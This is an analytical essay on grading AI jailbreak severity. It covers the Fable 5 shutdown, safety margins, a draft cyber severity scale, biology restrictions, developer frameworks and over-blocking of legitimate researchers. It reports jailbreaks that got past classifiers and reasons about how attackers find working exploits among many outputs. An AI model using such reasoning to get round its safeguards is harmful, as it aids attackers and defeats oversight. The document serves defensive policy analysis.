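Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

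If Anthropic is right, Amazon's technique leaked only work that a weak model could have done, which adds little to what an attacker already has. But the comparison covers only the outputs in Amazon's report, not what the same technique would have produced against harder targets. The 99% figure also applies to only one technique and doesn't cover new ones. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

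Critics disagreed about who was at fault. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, had seen Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion. She thought the researchers had asked questions that any defender would ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the jailbreak as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access.

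Others thought the safeguards had failed anyway. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) says it took only days to get round the restriction on cyberattacks. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied, in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information.

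Outsiders can settle the software claims in these disputes by running the code, but the chemistry claims need an expert and perhaps a laboratory.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier then reaches only requests in this margin. Anthropic says this describes the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June. More serious jailbreaks, whether narrow or universal, reach harmful behaviour.

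In a later description of these safeguards, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of physical equipment, debugging malicious software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a client's defences by attacking them, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
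| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, ordinary debugging, installing patches | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The boundary between finding a flaw and exploiting it matters because the tests that complete an exploit take so few resources. Anthropic says it blocks automatic exploit writing because attackers sometimes build exploits from published descriptions of flaws. But if a weaker model can write the exploit, the attacker may need only a description from the safety margin. Anthropic therefore also tries to block the discovery of very complex flaws that usually only top experts would find.

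Prohibited debugging is harder to separate from benign debugging, because malicious and ordinary software may produce the same error message. Even a perfect classifier could prevent only repairs that involve Fable 5, since an attacker can take an ordinary coding error to another model.

### A severity scale for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four axes and was meant to give companies and governments a common way to describe future cases like Fable 5.

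| Axis | What lowers the score | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would be severe |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Using the jailbreak takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
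| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders may raise the level but never lower it. They might raise it because one output is dangerous enough on its own, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others.

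A jailbreak that provides no capability gain scores CJS-0, regardless of other factors. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that helped someone discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same output would score CJS-0 today because any scanner can detect the flaw.

Under that rule, Amazon's finding would probably have scored zero too, because weaker models matched it. That score may be correct, but a company has an obvious interest in a scale on which its own worst public incident scores so low. The rule also makes each score depend on other companies' safeguards. If one capable model is easy to jailbreak, a leak of the same ability from a well-guarded model adds less risk. This reasoning is sound for a single leak, but every developer could use it to excuse its own leaks by citing another developer's.

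Another weakness is that the scale adds its axis scores, so a high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another. In the repair model, harm is the chance of a working attack multiplied by its severity, so a very low value for either keeps the harm low. The scale also counts severity as part of capability gain instead of scoring it separately. A score that is too low can be raised, but the scale has no correction for one that is too high.

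### When running the code does the choosing

A jailbreak may produce many answers of which only a few work. The draft lowers the jailbreak's capability gain if the attacker needs expertise to pick out the ones that work, because the attacker has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

Suppose a jailbreak yields 100 different exploits and four of them work. Someone who tries them in random order needs about 20 tests on average to find one that works. At one minute per test, that takes 20 minutes. An expert who could recognize a working exploit at sight would save about 19 minutes, so lacking that expertise causes almost no delay. If the 100 answers were laboratory procedures that each took three weeks to test, the same search would take about 14 months, and the expert would save more than a year.

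The discount should therefore not apply when an attacker can find the working outputs by running the code. The draft already implies this, because it requires both a high rate of bad outputs and a need for expertise before the discount applies. But a grader could see 96 failures in 100 and lower the score without asking how the attacker would find the other four. The failures might count twice, since a technique that needs many retries also scores lower on ease of weaponization.

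In some software attacks the discount is still reasonable. If the output is a list of suspected flaws, turning each one into a test may take an expert or a strong model. An attacker who can't build a good copy of the target has to test the outputs on the live system, where each failure may raise an alarm. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, the attackers couldn't use a program to check whether a stolen document was as important as Claude had rated it.

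A better rule would base the discount on how much time and money an attacker needs to find a working output. Graders could record what share of outputs works, how much time and money one check takes, and whether the attacker can run the check in private. They should also note whether the jailbroken model can run code itself. An agent that tests its own exploits can discard the failures before the attacker sees them, so a technique that looks unreliable in a chat window might be quite reliable in an agent.

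Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* makes a related criticism. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades, and Anthropic used it as a template. CVSS ratings leave out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected system. The article cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. It argues that a jailbreak score will also need to reflect what the model can reach and do on its own. The same jailbreak poses a different risk in a customer service chatbot than in an agent with access to a company's main systems.

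### Who does the grading

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mainly criticises developers for grading jailbreaks of their own models, often by rules outsiders cannot see. A company that promotes its safeguards has a reason to grade leniently. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and reports that even his organisation has had its severity ratings disputed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. Later, an outside body could receive and grade reports for the whole industry.

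The industry has made some progress towards a common scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system in November for rating jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. The system would make ratings more consistent, but they would not be independent, because the forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

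Developers rate biological and chemical leaks, but nobody appears to have published a comparable scale specifically for them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers how the company evaluates jailbreak severity and treats chemical and biological harm separately from cybersecurity. Anthropic and OpenAI also grade weapons-related jailbreaks that outside researchers submit to their reward programmes, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say these researchers can't see the grading rules and need permission to discuss their findings.

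They contrast this secrecy with Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which anyone can use without signing a confidentiality agreement. They attribute the difference to outside pressure after the June shutdown, not to the severity of the risk. Pressure may well explain the timing, but there is also more reason to be careful with biology than with cyber, because a published exploit loses much of its value once people install the patch, while a working biological procedure could stay dangerous for years.

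The difficulty of testing leaked output also makes it harder to grade. A researcher can run a leaked exploit to show that it works, but can't safely or legally test a leaked weapons procedure, so experts have to judge the procedure on paper. They may wrongly conclude that it works or that it doesn't, and the researcher has little evidence to support an appeal.

The closest public tools assess models and their safeguards rather than individual leaks. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions while answering safe ones. The test sorts questions by how dangerous the subject is, which could help with grading, but it doesn't show whether a particular leaked answer would work. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have government agencies set hazard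 levels for models and their safeguards, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

A scale for biology could keep the discount for unreliable answers, because a beginner has no easy way to pick out the good ones. But it would need to score narrow leaks more carefully. Help with working out why an experiment failed covers only one kind of task, so it might score low on breadth. Yet in the ten-step example from the repair model, that help alone cuts the average testing time from two years to less than four months.

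### Stricter rules for biology

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it allowed fewer questions about biology than about hacking, even though leaked biological output is slower to test. It blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic and that, in the company's tests, the model could give a malicious user significant help that they couldn't get elsewhere.

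The broad block also let Anthropic release the model sooner. Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could separate dangerous from harmless biology precisely enough. It says that waiting for one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

In August, after consulting experts, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block and retrained it. This cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Students, patients and doctors benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, because they can serve both medicine and weapons.

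Developers therefore did not set looser rules for biology, even though testing is slower there. The repair model doesn't imply that they should have, because expected harm also depends on how much damage a success would do.

The slowness of biological testing protects least against the attackers who could do the most with a leak. Anthropic mentions states that probably run biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a programme has laboratories, trained staff and years to work, so it can run many more tests than a beginner.

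### How OpenAI and Google sort the risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds for models, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also sufficiently reduce those risks during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews the safeguards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group also assesses the remaining risk before advising on release.

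Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses critical and tracked capability levels. Google identifies a risk, assesses how large it would be without safeguards, adds safeguards, and then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It uses the same process for misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for cyberattacks.

Both companies therefore start from what a model can do, and each uses one structure for software and weapons risks. The cost of testing can affect their decisions indirectly, by changing their estimate of how much harm a capability would cause. An assessor who looks only at the quality of a model's answers would miss this effect. Two models with equally good answers could pose different risks if one can also run experiments or diagnose failures.

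In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Cybersecurity was the first field in which OpenAI judged a model to be Critical, which fits verifier's law.

Google was similarly cautious with Gemini 4 Argon. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that the company at first withheld it from the public. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it went initially to selected security defenders. Developers also restrict hacking ability when it is strong enough, so Anthropic's choice of stricter rules for biology than for software in one model is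 not a general pattern.

### What test cost implies for each safeguard

The table shows what the earlier evidence implies for four safeguards. These are inferences from the repair model and the experiments, because nobody seems to have compared the safeguards across the three fields.

| Safeguard | Software | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making answers less accurate | Weak when the attacker has a good test | Stronger, but wastes honest researchers' time | Stronger without instruments, but wrong advice can injure people |
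| Blocking narrow leaks | Most useful for stages that weaker models can't do | Most useful for help with diagnosing failures | Useful for diagnosis and for advice on larger quantities |
| Limiting repeated requests | Weak if the attacker can finish elsewhere | Needs records that cover months | Needs records that cover days to months |
| Verifying users | Mainly checks identity and purpose | Can also check for a legitimate laboratory | Can also check for a legitimate laboratory and supplies |

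In the repair model, making answers less accurate prevents misuse mainly where tests are scarce. That is a reason to do it in biology, but undisclosed errors also harm honest users most there. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 biology requests, only one of them malicious, and the model secretly gives all 1,000 users a flawed answer. If one in ten acts on it and loses three weeks, honest researchers lose about 300 weeks of work. In chemistry, some of them might also start a fire or breathe something poisonous. Sending the request to a weaker model and telling the user, as Anthropic does, also reduces the quality of the answer, but an honest researcher then knows to be careful or look elsewhere.

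The narrow leaks most worth blocking differ by field. In software, the exploit experiments suggest blocking whichever piece is hardest to get elsewhere. In laboratory work, a correct answer to one question leaves many other possible faults, so developers gain more by blocking help with learning from failed tests, which is useful again after every failure.

Limits on repeated requests work only on activity the developer can see. Someone repairing an exploit can run hundreds of tests at home and ask a different model about the errors. The developer's best chance to stop them comes earlier, while they are still trying different jailbreaks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success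 in ten attempts would be 44% for the first model and 13% for the second. Over 100 attempts, it would reach 76% even for the second. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why closing an account after a few suspicious requests can matter more than a small improvement in the classifier.

A person testing a biological procedure sends requests much more slowly. If they return after each three-week experiment, no more than two requests fall within the 30 days that Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data. A limit on requests per hour would never affect them. The developer would need to keep records of suspicious accounts for longer, which would reduce every user's privacy, and an attacker could still open a new account between experiments.

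Monitoring also costs money. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses of its models. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Some of that monitoring is presumably aimed at the models' own behaviour rather than at users, since it followed a security incident.

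User checks can distinguish between people who send identical requests. In software, where nearly anyone can test an exploit, a check mainly establishes who the user is and whether they have permission to attack the system. In biology and chemistry, it can also confirm that the user works in a supervised laboratory. But the people who pass are also best able to repair a flawed answer. An employee who turned malicious would have a more permissive model, good equipment and enough expertise to work out why an attempt failed. Developers therefore need to keep monitoring verified users, preferably also using the laboratory's own records of orders and experiments.

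### The cost to legitimate researchers

Almost everyone these safeguards block has a legitimate purpose. SecureBio says the vast majority of AI use in biology is legitimate and only a narrow set of information needs securing. After the August update, Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It cited the blood pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom, as an example of why legitimate and dangerous research are hard to separate.

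Safeguards can block honest users without stopping dishonest ones. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco got biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation. It also reports that the CDC, the US public health agency, was among the users blocked.

Security researchers have similar complaints. The new classifier that ended the Fable 5 shutdown also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The Resilient Cyber article reports that its author was moved to a weaker model for asking Fable 5 to find recent papers on jailbreaks. Moussouris warned that defenders need AI models to help find flaws if they are to keep up with attackers.

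Delays affect security teams and biologists differently. When an attacker can turn a patch into an exploit within hours, a defender who waits a week for approval may be too late. A biologist whose experiment takes three weeks can more easily wait a few days for a one-time check, but loses much more if the best model stays unavailable for months. Advance approval is therefore especially useful for security teams, and a permanent route to access is especially useful for biologists. Google's Fairwind Program gives vetted defenders advance approval, and Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program that gives life science professionals less restricted biology help from its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.
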